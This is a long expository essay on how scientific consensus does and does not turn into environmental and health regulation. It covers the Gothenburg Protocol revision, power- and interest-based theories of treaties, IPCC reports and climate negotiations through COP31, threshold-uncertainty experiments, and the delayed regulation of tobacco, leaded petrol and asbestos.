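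Ecosystems recovered more slowly than emissions fell. While European emissions dropped by about 40%, the area of Norway that received more sulphur than it could tolerate kept growing until 1995.

### The Gothenburg Protocol and its revision

The next agreement, the Gothenburg Protocol of 1999, covered several pollutants at once. Limiting one gas alone made little sense because nitrogen oxides acidify soil, fertilise some plants so that they crowd out others, and help to form ozone near the ground. IIASA extended RAINS to include them before governments signed the agreement. The protocol's limits for 2010 were meant to cut Europe's sulphur emissions by at least 63% from 1990 levels, nitrogen oxides by 41%, volatile organic compounds (which also form ozone) by 40% and ammonia by 17%.

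By then doctors had linked fine particles in the air to early deaths, and health became the main reason for further cuts. In 2012 the parties added fine particles to the protocol, but the amendment took effect only in 2019. Some governments accepted it even later, including Italy in December 2025, according to a United Nations notice.

The parties are now revising the protocol again. In December 2025 the Executive Body agreed to base the new calculations on halving the harm to health and ecosystems across the region by 2040, compared with 2015. *Air Convention advances Gothenburg Protocol revision*, published by the environmental group AirClim, points to two choices that affect how demanding this goal is. The modellers will assume that the population stays the same. This assumption makes the target easier to reach, because the population is ageing and older people are more likely to die from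 polluted air. AirClim expects it to produce fairly modest new commitments for the European Union. The parties also have to decide whether the halving applies to the most sensitive ecosystems or to those of medium sensitivity. The first option would require much larger cuts, especially in ammonia, which comes mostly from farms.

At talks in May 2026 the European Union asked the modellers to present fewer scenarios, to avoid "scenario fatigue", and to treat ageing only as a side calculation (Council of the European Union, *Convention on Long Range Transboundary Air Pollution (CLRTAP)*, 2026). The main dispute was over the protocol's technical annexes, which set emission limits for power plants, vehicles and other sources. The Union wants to simplify them because their length and detail have kept some countries from joining, but it also wants to keep some binding limits. Britain had argued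 the previous December for making the annex on farming voluntary.

In July 2024 the European Commission asked for authority to negotiate the revision in preparation for the Executive Body's session opening on 7 December 2026, as Agence Europe's *European Commission asks EU Council for authorisation to renegotiate Protocol* reported. But the European Union has already backed a plan to finish the negotiations in 2028.

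## Explanations from power and interest

Swedish diplomats raised acid rain at the OECD in 1967, but European governments agreed on firm cuts only after West Germany, one of the continent's strongest states, began to argue for them in 1982. Some critics of Haas argue that in such cases powerful states make the rules and choose the experts who suit them. Others argue that a state joins a treaty when the harm it avoids is greater than the cost of acting. On either account, governments could reach much the same agreements without an epistemic community.

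### Powerful states and their chosen experts

Krasner, who wrote the standard definition of a regime, later used the history of telecommunications and satellites to argue that power shapes regimes. States negotiating in these areas agreed that they needed common rules, but each wanted the rules that favoured it. In Krasner's account, shared knowledge may convince governments that some agreement is better than none, but power determines which agreement they get, because a strong state can decide who takes part, set the procedure, and change what the others stand to gain or lose.

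A polluting state also has power over its neighbours, because they cannot clean up without its cooperation. Sprinz (1992), in *The Impact of International and Domestic Factors*, describes a study by Sætevik of the treaties protecting the North Sea. Countries that received more pollution than they sent out wanted stricter rules than net exporters did. This balance explained their positions better than the vulnerability of their own environment did.

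A strong government can fund its own research and choose its advisers, so it does not have to reject expert advice. American and Soviet seismologists divided by nationality in 1959, and Dunlop cites a later survey which found that the policy preferences of nuclear scientists in the United States and the European Union varied with their country and their left-right politics. A minister may therefore be able to guess what an expert will recommend before appointing one. A minister can also choose experts whose views few specialists share. Around 2000, South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, gave a hearing to dissidents who denied that HIV causes AIDS, although almost all specialists accepted that it does.

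Power explains which states get their way better than it explains what they want. West Germany was as strong in 1979, when it resisted firm commitments to cut sulphur emissions, as it was three years later, when it supported them. An explanation based on power therefore needs an account of why a strong state prefers one rule to another, and critics usually point to the state's interests.

### Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's model

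The simplest account of interests compares two quantities for each country:

net gain = damage the treaty prevents in that country − cost of that country's own cuts

In interest-based explanations, a government signs an agreement if it expects the benefits to exceed the costs. It needs figures to compare them, but any competent ministry can collect these, so the explanation does not require a network of experts with shared values and a common policy aim. The American estimate that the benefits of cutting CFCs would be many times the cost fits this account well.

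In *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*, Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta (1994) classified countries by how vulnerable their environment was to a pollutant and how much reducing it would cost as a share of national income. They used this classification to predict what each country would demand.

| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost of cuts** | Bystander: has little reason to act but would lose little by it | Pusher: demands strict rules |
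| **High cost of cuts** | Dragger: resists strict rules | Intermediate: wants protection but finds it expensive |

A country's position in this table can change. If engineers find a cheaper substitute, a dragger can become a bystander and an intermediate can become a pusher. Richer countries can have a similar effect by paying part of a poorer country's costs. Governments of countries with firms that sold cleaner technology also tended to favour stricter rules on both ozone and acid rain.

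The labels are relative. A country counts as highly vulnerable if it is above a chosen threshold or the group average, so two countries with almost the same figures can fall on opposite sides of the line. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002) accept in *National Self-interest* that the method is less reliable when countries differ little.

### How well the model predicted positions

The model did best on ozone, where its predictions were largely right. Its two important errors were classing West Germany as a dragger and the United States as an intermediate, when both supported large cuts by the end of the talks. Falling costs may explain part of the error on West Germany. According to Benedick, West Germany announced in 1990 that it would end its use of CFCs by 1995, after its officials concluded that substitutes were close to commercial use for nearly every purpose. This does not explain why it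 already supported large cuts in 1987.

The results on acid rain were weaker. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta tested the model on the 1985 sulphur protocol. They left out the United States, Canada and Turkey because the European monitoring network covered them too poorly or not at all. The model explained the pushers well, but countries of the other three types mostly behaved alike and did little, although the model predicted that bystanders and intermediates would be more willing to act than draggers. A single label for each country also hides disagreements inside its government. Britain's environment department was willing to sign the protocol, but Prime Minister Thatcher overruled it.

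Two other researchers applied the model to climate change. Rowlands (1995) scored 24 countries on their vulnerability to rising seas and damage to farming, and on the cost of cutting emissions. He predicted which of three kinds of behaviour each country would show and was right for 11. Random guessing would have been right for eight on average, so the model added little. In an undergraduate thesis, *Explaining the Negotiating Positions of Countries Within the Paris Agreement*, Schuster (2018) found the model exactly right about a third of the time and roughly right about two thirds of the time.

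Vulnerability seems to be the weaker of the model's two factors. In Sprinz's own analysis of acid rain, support for regulation was more closely associated with the cost of cuts and access to technology than with the pollution a country received from abroad. Schuster cites work on climate policy which found that a country's vulnerability did not reliably predict its efforts to cut emissions. Some critics have proposed dropping vulnerability from the model. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta reply that costs alone cannot explain why a country would accept an expensive remedy for a problem that does not affect it. They point to Finland, which was willing to pay to clean up pollution in neighbouring parts of Russia because the pollution also harmed Finland.

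Comparing CFCs with methyl bromide under the ozone treaty supports the interest-based account. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* argues that the treaty was a "best-case scenario" for CFC producers, because replacing the gases was an economic opportunity for them. Parties were slower to phase out methyl bromide, a fumigant used mainly on strawberries and tomatoes, although it came under the same treaty and assessment panels. The comparison is imperfect, because methyl bromide also has natural sources and scientists were less sure how much of it came from farms. In *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol*, Grundmann (1998) thought that neither a chemical company's search for profit nor expert consensus alone could explain the treaty.

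### Sebenius's bargaining critique

James Sebenius, a negotiation scholar who had served on the American delegation to the law of the sea talks, objected to how both sides framed the dispute. *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation* (Sebenius, 1992) described an epistemic community as a "natural coalition" of believers, whose members want a policy adopted rather than a material reward. They still need enough supporters to make the policy work, and they have to overcome or buy off any group able to block it. Sebenius found almost no theory of bargaining in Haas's approach.

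Sebenius's main concept is the zone of possible agreement, the range of deals that every party prefers to having no deal. Suppose country A will accept a treaty if it cuts emissions by at least 30%, and country B will accept one that cuts them by at most 40%. The zone runs from 30% to 40%. If scientists then persuade B that the pollution is more harmful than it thought, B might accept up to 70%. The experts have made a much stricter treaty possible but not certain, because B will still bargain for the smallest cut it can get, and the treaty may require only 35%.

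Country A could also have widened the zone without any scientists, by threatening to stop importing B's goods. Having no treaty would then be worse for B, which might also accept a cut of up to 70%. Persuasion and pressure can lead to the same treaty, so readers cannot tell from the text alone which one changed B's position. Sebenius therefore thought it was a mistake to treat power and knowledge as competing explanations, since negotiators use both to change what the other side will accept.

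Sebenius also had evidence that interests do not determine the result. In one exercise, experienced negotiators from many countries played either a Middle Eastern government or a multinational company, with private instructions that fixed how much their side valued every possible term. The agreements varied widely even though the interests were the same each time. This counts against Krasner as well as Haas. Krasner held that strong states choose among deals that could not be made better for one party without making another worse off. Sebenius replied that nobody had shown this for telecommunications, where the amount of conflict suggested that states had missed better deals.

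Expertise can still matter if the bargaining critique is right. A network of experts can bargain for allies and yet differ from a lobby in the way Haas described. But a researcher who finds that a policy followed expert advice also has to establish who else supported it and what they received in return.

### The choice of cases

Another objection is that researchers have mostly studied cases where experts succeeded. Cross found that most work on epistemic communities consists of single case studies. Scholars who choose a treaty because scientists helped to write it will find that scientists mattered, but will learn nothing about talks in which equally united scientists failed. Anthony Zito, who studied experts and acid rain policy in the European Union, openly chose an easy test, expecting the Union to be receptive because it offered experts many ways into policymaking. Such a case is useful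 mainly if the experts fail, since their success there is weak evidence that they would succeed in less receptive settings.

Haas's 1992 collection is less open to this charge than much of the work that followed. It included the commodity talks, in which new knowledge undermined cooperation, and whaling, in which the scientists had strong rivals. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta also chose two well-known negotiations that produced treaties, but they tried to explain each country's position, including those of countries that resisted, so their design could show where the model was wrong.

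### Who estimates the interests

Haas's supporters have a strong reply to the interest-based model. Governments cannot observe their vulnerability or their costs directly, so they rely on experts to estimate both. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, for example, took their figures for vulnerability to acid rain from the first European maps of critical loads, and their costs from calculations by IIASA, the institute that built the RAINS model. The interest-based model therefore does not show that states could have worked out their interests without scientists.

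The maps also appeared in 1991, six years after the protocol whose supporters they were meant to explain. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta called this a second-best method and argued that the sensitivity of soils and lakes had changed little. That may be true, but ministers did not have the maps in 1985. The difference between real and perceived vulnerability may be one reason why this half of the model predicted so badly.

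Sprinz and Vaahtoranta based their measure of vulnerability to ozone loss on what decision makers knew in the early 1980s. Researchers established only after the Montreal Protocol that ozone loss was much worse near the poles. A new calculation in 1990 could have rated some northern countries as more vulnerable than in 1985, although their distance from the pole was the same. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta later accepted the general point. They wrote that it is the "scientifically informed perception" of a risk that can move decision makers, and that this perception can change while the environment does not. They added that the same applies to costs.

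The concession could make their model impossible to disprove, because if interests include whatever a government believes, any change of position can be explained as a change of belief. To avoid this, a researcher has to establish what officials thought about the damage and the costs before they changed position, using evidence other than the position itself.

### West Germany as a test

West Germany's change of position on acid rain is a useful test of explanations from power and interest, because between 1979 and 1982 its material situation hardly changed, and the main change was in what Germans believed about the health of their forests. The country had much the same power stations, and cleaning their smoke was still expensive. The forests cannot have gone from healthy to dying in three years.

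Sprinz and Vaahtoranta cite the case as proof that vulnerability matters, but the forecasts were mostly wrong, so the case supports only the claim that perceived vulnerability matters. A model based on the forests' actual condition would have classified West Germany the same way in both years and missed the change.

The case only partly supports Haas. It shows that a scientific claim can change what a state wants, but experts had not reached a consensus on this one, and the rise of the Greens also put pressure on the government. Fear for the forests helped the Greens, so the two causes are hard to separate. West Germany also kept its controls when the forecasts proved wrong, by which time its electricity companies had paid for the equipment.

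### Where the predictions differ

All three explanations can account for a treaty that a strong state wanted, whose benefits exceeded its costs and that scientists recommended. The ozone treaty nearly fits this description, which is why scholars from each school have cited it as support. The explanations make different predictions when strength, interests and knowledge would lead to different outcomes.

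| Explanation | What it alone predicts | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Terms follow the wishes of the strongest states, and change when their strength does, even if the science and the costs stay the same | The 1963 test ban, which left the superpowers free to test underground | The Mediterranean, where the list of pollutants grew as French dominance declined |
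| Interest | Countries with the same scientific reports take different positions, according to damage and cost, and change them when a cheaper substitute appears | West Germany's decision in 1990 to end its use of CFCs | West Germany on acid rain in 1982 |
| Knowledge | A country changes position after a new finding although its damage and costs are the same, and countries with well-placed experts move before similar countries without them | Algeria and Egypt in the 1980s | Britain's resistance to deep cuts in CFCs until 1988 |

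Sprinz and Vaahtoranta also extended their model to what countries do after a treaty is signed. They expect a vulnerable country with low costs to meet or exceed the treaty's requirements, and such a country has some reason to do so even if it never signs. They expect a country with high costs and little to fear to do little, whatever it has signed. If they are right, signing adds little to what a country's interests already lead it to do. Haas expected treaties to have more effect, by changing what governments want.

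## Climate treaties and the gap between agreed hazard and agreed remedy

Climate change severely tests the idea that expert agreement leads to stricter rules. In 1988 governments set up their own panel of experts, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and have endorsed all six of its main reports. In 1990 the panel's scientists wrote that people could warm the planet, and by 2021 they wrote that people had undoubtedly done so. Over the same period, states moved from binding limits on emissions to pledges that each country sets for itself.

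### Certainty and commitments from 1990 to 2021

The IPCC's *Policymakers Summary* of 1990 stated as certain that emissions were raising the concentrations of carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases, and that this would warm the Earth's surface. Scientists were less sure that the warming had begun. Temperatures had risen by 0.3 to 0.6°C in a century, which fitted the models but could also have been natural variation. Scientists did not expect to detect greenhouse warming unequivocally for a decade or more.

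McSweeney (2021), in *IPCC*, collected the panel's statements on human influence, and the table sets them beside what states did next.

| Report | Conclusion about human influence | What states did next |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | People are capable of raising the global temperature | 1992: a framework convention aims to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, with no binding limits |
| 1995 | The evidence suggests a "discernible" influence | 1997: the Kyoto Protocol binds industrial countries to cut their combined emissions to at least 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012 |
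| 2001 | Greenhouse gases "likely" (at least 66%) caused most recent warming | 2001: the United States rejects Kyoto, which takes effect without it in 2005 |
| 2007 | "Very likely" (at least 90%) | 2009: the Copenhagen Accord names a limit of 2°C and relies on voluntary pledges |
| 2013 | "Extremely likely" (at least 95%) that people were the dominant cause | 2015: the Paris Agreement aims for well below 2°C, and each country sets its own target |
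| 2021 | "Unequivocal" that people have warmed the climate | 2026: the United States leaves the Paris Agreement |

The only binding emissions cuts followed the IPCC's 1995 report, one of its most cautious. Those cuts covered a limited group, because China and India had no targets, the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol and Canada withdrew in 2011. Governments went to Copenhagen to agree on a successor, but the conference only "took note" of an accord that a smaller group had drafted. The Paris Agreement requires every party to submit a pledge and update it every five years, but not to achieve it. Greater scientific certainty may have helped bring in more countries, since nearly every state joined the agreement, but it did not make their obligations stricter.

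The panel became more certain because it had more evidence. According to IPCC (2007), researchers preparing the 2001 report looked for the pattern of warming that greenhouse gases should produce and found it in the temperature records. Natural variability was unlikely to hide the human effect, even when they doubled their estimate of it.

Scientists were less certain about how dangerous climate change would be than about its cause. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and it did not narrow this range until 2021, to 2.5 to 4°C. The panel also became less sure that the Atlantic currents that warm Europe would not collapse. In 2013 it rated a collapse this century "very unlikely", meaning a chance of 10% or less, but in 2021 it had only "medium confidence" that there would be no abrupt collapse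 before 2100.

### How the panel writes and approves its reports

Governments take part at the start and end of each report. Under the IPCC (2013) procedures, they agree on its outline and, along with observer organisations, nominate authors. An elected bureau chooses the authors and must seek a range of views and regions. The authors assess published research and do not carry out new studies for the panel. Outside experts review the first draft, and governments and experts review the second.

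Governments accept the chapters as a whole, and the cover must state that they have not approved them in detail. They approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus, while the scientists check that each change agrees with the chapters. IPCC (2024) describes this process as a dialogue between the report's writers and its users. Line-by-line approval also makes it awkward for a government to dispute a finding later, because its own delegates approved the sentence.

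This procedure produced the 2021 statement on human influence. Luxembourg proposed the word "unequivocal", and Saudi Arabia, China and India opposed it. Saudi Arabia accepted a compromise after a small editorial change, and the statement passed.

Governments have treated findings about remedies less favourably than findings about the hazard. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared drafts and final versions of eight summaries and found that all eight grew, by 17 to 53%. In the 2013 summary on physical science, the passage on observed warming grew from 132 words to 217. In the 2014 summary on cutting emissions, the section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233, and the summary lost three figures that sorted emissions by countries' region or income.

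The researchers' evidence suggests that government approval does not mainly weaken the science. They classified 886 changes to the 2014 summary on impacts, and the scientists had made 598 of them before the final session, mostly for clarity and rigour. One of the researchers, Christopher Field, had co-chaired that report, so this is partly an insider's judgement. The cuts to the section on cooperation, however, are documented.

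The most contested findings are those that imply a share for each country. The 2013 report linked warming to the total carbon dioxide ever emitted, which implies a fixed budget that countries would have to divide. According to *Changing climate change*, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the passage, and it was reportedly the last part of the summary to win approval.

### What stayed in dispute

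Countries disagree over past responsibility because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long. According to the 1990 report, if all carbon dioxide emissions had stopped that year, about half of the increase in concentration caused by people would remain in 2100. Countries that industrialised early have therefore contributed more to the problem than their current emissions suggest. Developing countries argue that early industrialisers should cut emissions first and pay others to follow, while richer countries point to the fast growth of emissions elsewhere. Bomzan (2022), in *IPCC*, reports long disputes within the panel between developed and developing countries over the phrase "losses and damages" in that year's summary. Poorer states use almost the same phrase when they ask for money to cover climate damage.

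Economists reduce future sums by a yearly percentage, the discount rate, to compare them with present ones. The choice of rate matters for climate policy because most of the damage comes long after the spending that would prevent it. A loss of $1 trillion a century from now counts as about $226 billion today at a rate of 1.5%, but only about $8 billion at 5%. Two economists who agree on the physical science can therefore recommend very different emissions cuts.

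Scientists have also not established how much warming is acceptable. The Copenhagen Accord attributed the 2°C limit to "the scientific view", but Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, write that no such view exists. Researchers agree that dangerous thresholds exist but not on where they are. A year after Copenhagen, governments were discussing 1.5°C, and the Paris Agreement mentions both figures.

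Technology explains much of the contrast with ozone. In 1990 the panel estimated that holding atmospheric concentrations steady would require immediately cutting emissions of carbon dioxide by more than 60% and of CFC-12 by 75 to 85%. That year governments agreed to phase out CFCs entirely. Chemical companies had substitutes almost ready, whereas fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy. Governments still disagree about how fast to give up these fuels and how far to rely on removing carbon dioxide from the air.

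### Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested whether uncertainty about a danger threshold could itself prevent cooperation. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, put them in groups of ten, and gave them instructions that did not mention climate.

Each of the ten players could buy up to 20 chips for a common project, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. The cheap chips stood for ordinary emission cuts and the expensive ones for removing carbon dioxide from the air. Every chip anyone bought paid each player €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, every player lost money. Before buying, players proposed a group total and pledged how much they would contribute themselves, but neither was binding.

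The researchers ran four versions of the game, with ten groups in each. In the basic version, a group needed 150 chips to avoid a loss of €15 per player, and everyone knew it. Eight groups succeeded, and in each of the two failures one player bought far less than they had pledged. In another version the threshold was still 150, but a computerised wheel set the loss at random between €10 and €20 after the players had chosen. All ten groups succeeded.

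Cooperation collapsed when the wheel set the threshold instead, at any number from 100 to 200. Groups bought 77 chips on average. Only one bought enough to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and its chance was 7%. When both the loss and the threshold were uncertain, groups averaged 80 chips and none avoided the loss. Players in the two versions with an uncertain threshold proposed higher group totals than players who knew the threshold, but most then bought fewer chips than they had pledged.

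### Why an uncertain threshold undoes cooperation

Suppose everyone knows the threshold is 150 and nine players have bought 15 chips each, or 135 in all. The tenth can reach the threshold by buying ten cheap chips and five expensive ones for €6. She does so because the chips return €0.75 to her and save her from losing €15. If the others buy nothing, she buys nothing either, because the 20 chips she could buy would not reach 150 and each would cost her more than the five cents it returns.

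Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that no player can do better by changing course alone. Each player ends with €12.50 of spending money if everyone buys 15 chips, and €4 in debt if nobody buys any, which a separate €20 reserve covers. Game theorists call this a coordination problem, because the players all prefer the first outcome and only need to trust one another to choose it.

Now suppose that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between a minimum, Qmin, and a maximum, Qmax. Once the group has bought Qmin chips, each further chip raises the chance of safety by 1 ÷ (Qmax − Qmin). Let L be the loss, b the payment each player receives per chip, and c the price of an expensive chip. A player who cares only about her own average winnings buys one more chip if:

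b + L ÷ (Qmax − Qmin) ≥ c

Here b is €0.05, L is €15 and c is €1, so the condition becomes:

Qmax − Qmin ≤ 15 ÷ (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8

If the threshold lies between 100 and 200, each additional €1 chip is worth €0.20 (€0.05 + €0.15) to the player who buys it and €2 to all ten players together. The group would gain from buying all 200 chips, but each player does better by leaving the expense to others. Buying all 100 cheap chips only brings the group to the bottom of the range, where the chance of safety is still zero. The game is therefore a prisoners' dilemma, and in its only equilibrium nobody buys any chips.

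The formula also explains why an uncertain loss made so little difference. The average loss was still €15, and 150 chips still removed it completely.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested the predicted dividing line of 15.8 chips. They compared five thresholds, reusing the 2012 results for the known threshold and the widest range. They recruited 300 new students for the other three.

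| Threshold | Width of range | Value to the buyer of one more chip within the range | Average chips bought by a group | Groups certain to be safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | Not applicable | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | €1.55 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | €0.80 | 117.4 | None |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | €0.55 | 112.9 | None |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | €0.20 | 77.2 | None |

In the 145-to-155 version, the other six groups had a 30 to 80% chance of escaping the loss. Widening the range by only ten chips left every group certain to lose. Where the theory predicted that players would buy no chips, they still bought some, probably because the first ten were so cheap.

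### From student groups to states

One obvious objection is that ten students in a laboratory are in a different position from governments. The students were equal, played once and spent money the researchers had given them, whereas governments vary enormously in wealth and emissions, deal with one another for decades, and answer to voters and industries at home. Climate negotiators can also offer side payments or form smaller groups. Gosnell and Tavoni (2017), in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, cite the joint announcement on emissions by the United States and China, which many people read as an attempt to get less motivated countries to act.

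Later experiments have dealt with part of this objection. Hurlstone and colleagues had 240 people play over ten rounds in groups of six, so players could see whether others kept their word. Some groups knew they needed to contribute $120 to avoid a loss, and nine out of ten of these groups did so. Others knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240, and three out of ten of these groups reached $120.

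A third set of groups began with the same wide range, but the researchers told them halfway through that the threshold lay between $108 and $132. Seven of these ten groups reached $120. The ten groups contributed significantly more than groups without the warning, although with so few groups the difference in success rates could have been due to chance. Narrowing the range only to $84–$156 had little effect. The players were again equals, so the results do not show how rich and poor countries would behave.

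The 15.8-chip line is harder to apply to the climate. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the polar ice sheets are at risk somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, but nobody knows how much uncertainty, in parts per million, countries could tolerate and still cooperate. The experiments show that uncertainty about a threshold can be enough to stop people who would otherwise cooperate, but not that it is the main reason states have failed to cooperate on climate change.

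The ozone treaties suggest that states do not need a known threshold to act if cutting emissions pays for itself. The United States estimated that cutting CFCs would be worth many times the cost to the country even if it acted alone, which in the terms of the experiment means that b was larger than c. Barrett and Dannenberg give more credit to the Montreal Protocol's limits on trade with countries that stayed out, and they recommend similar measures for the climate.

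### Paris without an agreed remedy

Supporters of the Paris Agreement argue that it succeeded because negotiators stopped looking for an agreed remedy. The Kyoto Protocol divided a total emissions cut among countries, and the attempt to extend this approach failed at Copenhagen. Under Paris, governments share a goal and a reporting timetable, but each decides what to contribute. This kept arguments over responsibility and cost out of the text that everyone had to sign, and both the United States and China joined.

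This design is weak because pledges may add little to what countries would do anyway. *UN projections say world is losing ground* (Borenstein, 2026) reports UNEP's October 2026 estimates that the world will be 2.6°C warmer by 2100 than before industrialisation if countries keep all their promises, and 2.8°C warmer if they only continue on their current path. The pledges would therefore prevent about 0.2°C of warming. That is close to what Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's model would predict, since governments tend to promise what already suits them.

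The 2.6°C figure is higher than the previous year's, partly because the United States has formally left the agreement. President Trump announced the withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and a year later his government said it would also leave the 1992 convention and the IPCC. Harlan (2026), in *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress*, calls the abandoned American pledge the country's most consequential action on the climate. American emissions grew by 133 million tonnes in 2025. Yet emissions in the other G20 economies fell or grew more slowly, so the American decision has not yet led the rest to give up. This is some comfort to supporters of Paris, but it also suggests that those countries were cutting emissions for their own reasons.

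The annual conference of the convention's parties in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026, two days late and without its planned political agreement, the Antalya Pact. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union, which threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a "transition away from fossil fuels". They write for Third World Network, which takes the side of developing countries. Those countries also objected to parts of the draft, including its treatment of finance and of the EU's carbon charge on imports, a trade measure of roughly the kind that Barrett and Dannenberg recommend.

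Governments did agree on 36 other items, including climate finance and help for countries adapting to a warmer climate, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. They could not agree on the programme for raising ambition on emission cuts, on what national pledges should contain, or on changes to how they take decisions, and all three items go to next year's conference. The parties to the convention have never adopted a voting rule, so they decide by consensus, whereas a two-thirds majority can tighten the ozone controls.

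## The delay between scientific agreement and binding rules for tobacco, lead and asbestos

Rules on tobacco, lead and asbestos often came decades after doctors had shown that these products were killing people, even though a government could simply restrict or ban them. The remedy for climate change is more complicated, and negotiators still disagree about who should cut emissions and how fast.

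The length of the delay depends on which events mark its start and end. One workable method is to count from the first authoritative expert finding against a product, meaning one based on systematic data that other experts could check. The delay ends when the country where the experts worked issues its first binding rule on the hazard or when a treaty on it comes into force, whichever is earlier.

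### Tobacco

In England and Wales, recorded deaths from lung cancer rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors attributed the rise to better diagnosis, and others to car exhaust, tarred roads or smoking. *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) tested the link with tobacco in a case-control study, which compares the past habits of people who have a disease with those of similar people who do not.

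Interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals. For each one they also questioned a patient of the same sex and age group who did not have cancer, usually in the same hospital. Of the 649 men with lung cancer, only two had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 of the 649 men without cancer. The odds ratio, a standard measure of how strongly a habit goes with a disease, is therefore:

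(647 ÷ 2) ÷ (622 ÷ 27) ≈ 14

The odds of being a smoker were about 14 times as high among the men with lung cancer as among those without it. This figure is rough because only two of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, but lung cancer was also associated with heavier smoking. Among smokers, 26% of the men with lung cancer smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the others.

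The interviewers usually knew who was supposed to have lung cancer and might have pressed those patients harder. But they also interviewed 209 patients whom doctors had wrongly suspected of having it, and these patients reported smoking about as much as the others without the disease. Inhaling seemed to make no difference, which did not fit the other results, but Doll and Hill still concluded that smoking was an important cause. The American researchers Wynder and Graham had found much the same that year among 605 men with lung cancer.

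In 1964 an official US committee of ten scientists concluded from such studies that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, had let the tobacco companies reject any candidate for the committee, which made it hard for them to call it biased. In 1965 Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packets, but the same law stopped regulators from requiring warnings in advertisements until 1969. Britain banned cigarette advertising on television in 1965.

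States adopted the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in 2003, and it came into force in 2005. Parties have to put large warnings on packets, protect people from smoke in workplaces and public places, and ban tobacco advertising as far as their constitutions allow. Many rich countries already had such rules, so the treaty mostly helped to spread them. It now has 183 parties. The United States signed it in 2004 but has never ratified it. Some governments have gone further than the treaty requires. Since November 2025, the Maldives has banned anyone born in 2007 or later from smoking.

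### Lead in paint and petrol

Lead had a treaty much earlier, the International Labour Organisation's *Convention concerning the use of white lead in painting* (1921). States agreed to ban white lead, a common pigment, from most indoor painting, though they could exempt railway stations and factories. The convention came into force in 1923. By August 1949, 27 states had ratified it, but Britain, Germany and the United States had not. Hungary ratified on condition that it would be bound only once France, Britain and Germany had joined, which suggests that it worried about foreign competitors. The United States did not ban lead paint indoors until 1971 (Needleman and Gee, *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*).

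American companies began adding lead to petrol around the time of the paint convention. Thomas Midgley, a General Motors chemist who later invented CFCs, found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from "knocking", or igniting fuel too early. In 1924 workers who made the additive began to hallucinate, and about a dozen died. At a government conference in May 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be used almost everywhere before the public noticed. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, called it an "apparent gift of God".

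A government committee spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage workers and factory workers. In 1926 it found "no good grounds" for banning the gasoline additive tetraethyl lead if its use was regulated, but warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and that research had to continue. The Public Health Service never did this research, and for the next 40 years Ethyl and General Motors paid for all the studies of the additive. Their leading toxicologist, Robert Kehoe, found lead in workers who did not handle it and later in farmers in a remote Mexican village. He argued that lead in the body was natural and that ordinary amounts were therefore not very harmful.

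The geochemist Clair Patterson showed that common levels of lead were far above natural ones. While measuring lead in meteorites to date the Earth, he had needed an exceptionally clean laboratory to keep out airborne lead. In 1965 he argued that typical Americans carried about 100 times as much lead in their bodies as people would in an unpolluted world. In 1969 he and two colleagues reported that lead in Greenland's snow had risen roughly 200-fold since 800 BC, most sharply after 1940.

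In 1973 the EPA issued rules to cut lead in American petrol in stages. Carmakers needed lead-free fuel because lead ruins the platinum in catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases. According to the Oxford Lead Symposium, the agency also gave health as a reason, in case engineers invented converters without platinum. Companies challenged the rules up to the Supreme Court and lost. Children's blood lead fell quickly as lead in the air declined.

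Other countries followed over nearly five decades. According to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), 117 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002, and Algeria, the last to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021. Many small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel. Since May 2025 companies in the European Union have needed special authorisation to use tetraethyl lead, and the United States aims to end leaded aviation fuel by the end of 2030.

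### Asbestos

Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, trace the first official warning to 1898, when the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that jagged particles of asbestos dust were injuring workers. In 1906 a London doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. Nobody checked the claim, and the inquiry did not add asbestos to its list of causes of industrial disease. The historian Peter Bartrip, in *Too little too late*, argues that these reports look like proof only in hindsight, and that there was no compelling evidence until the late 1920s.

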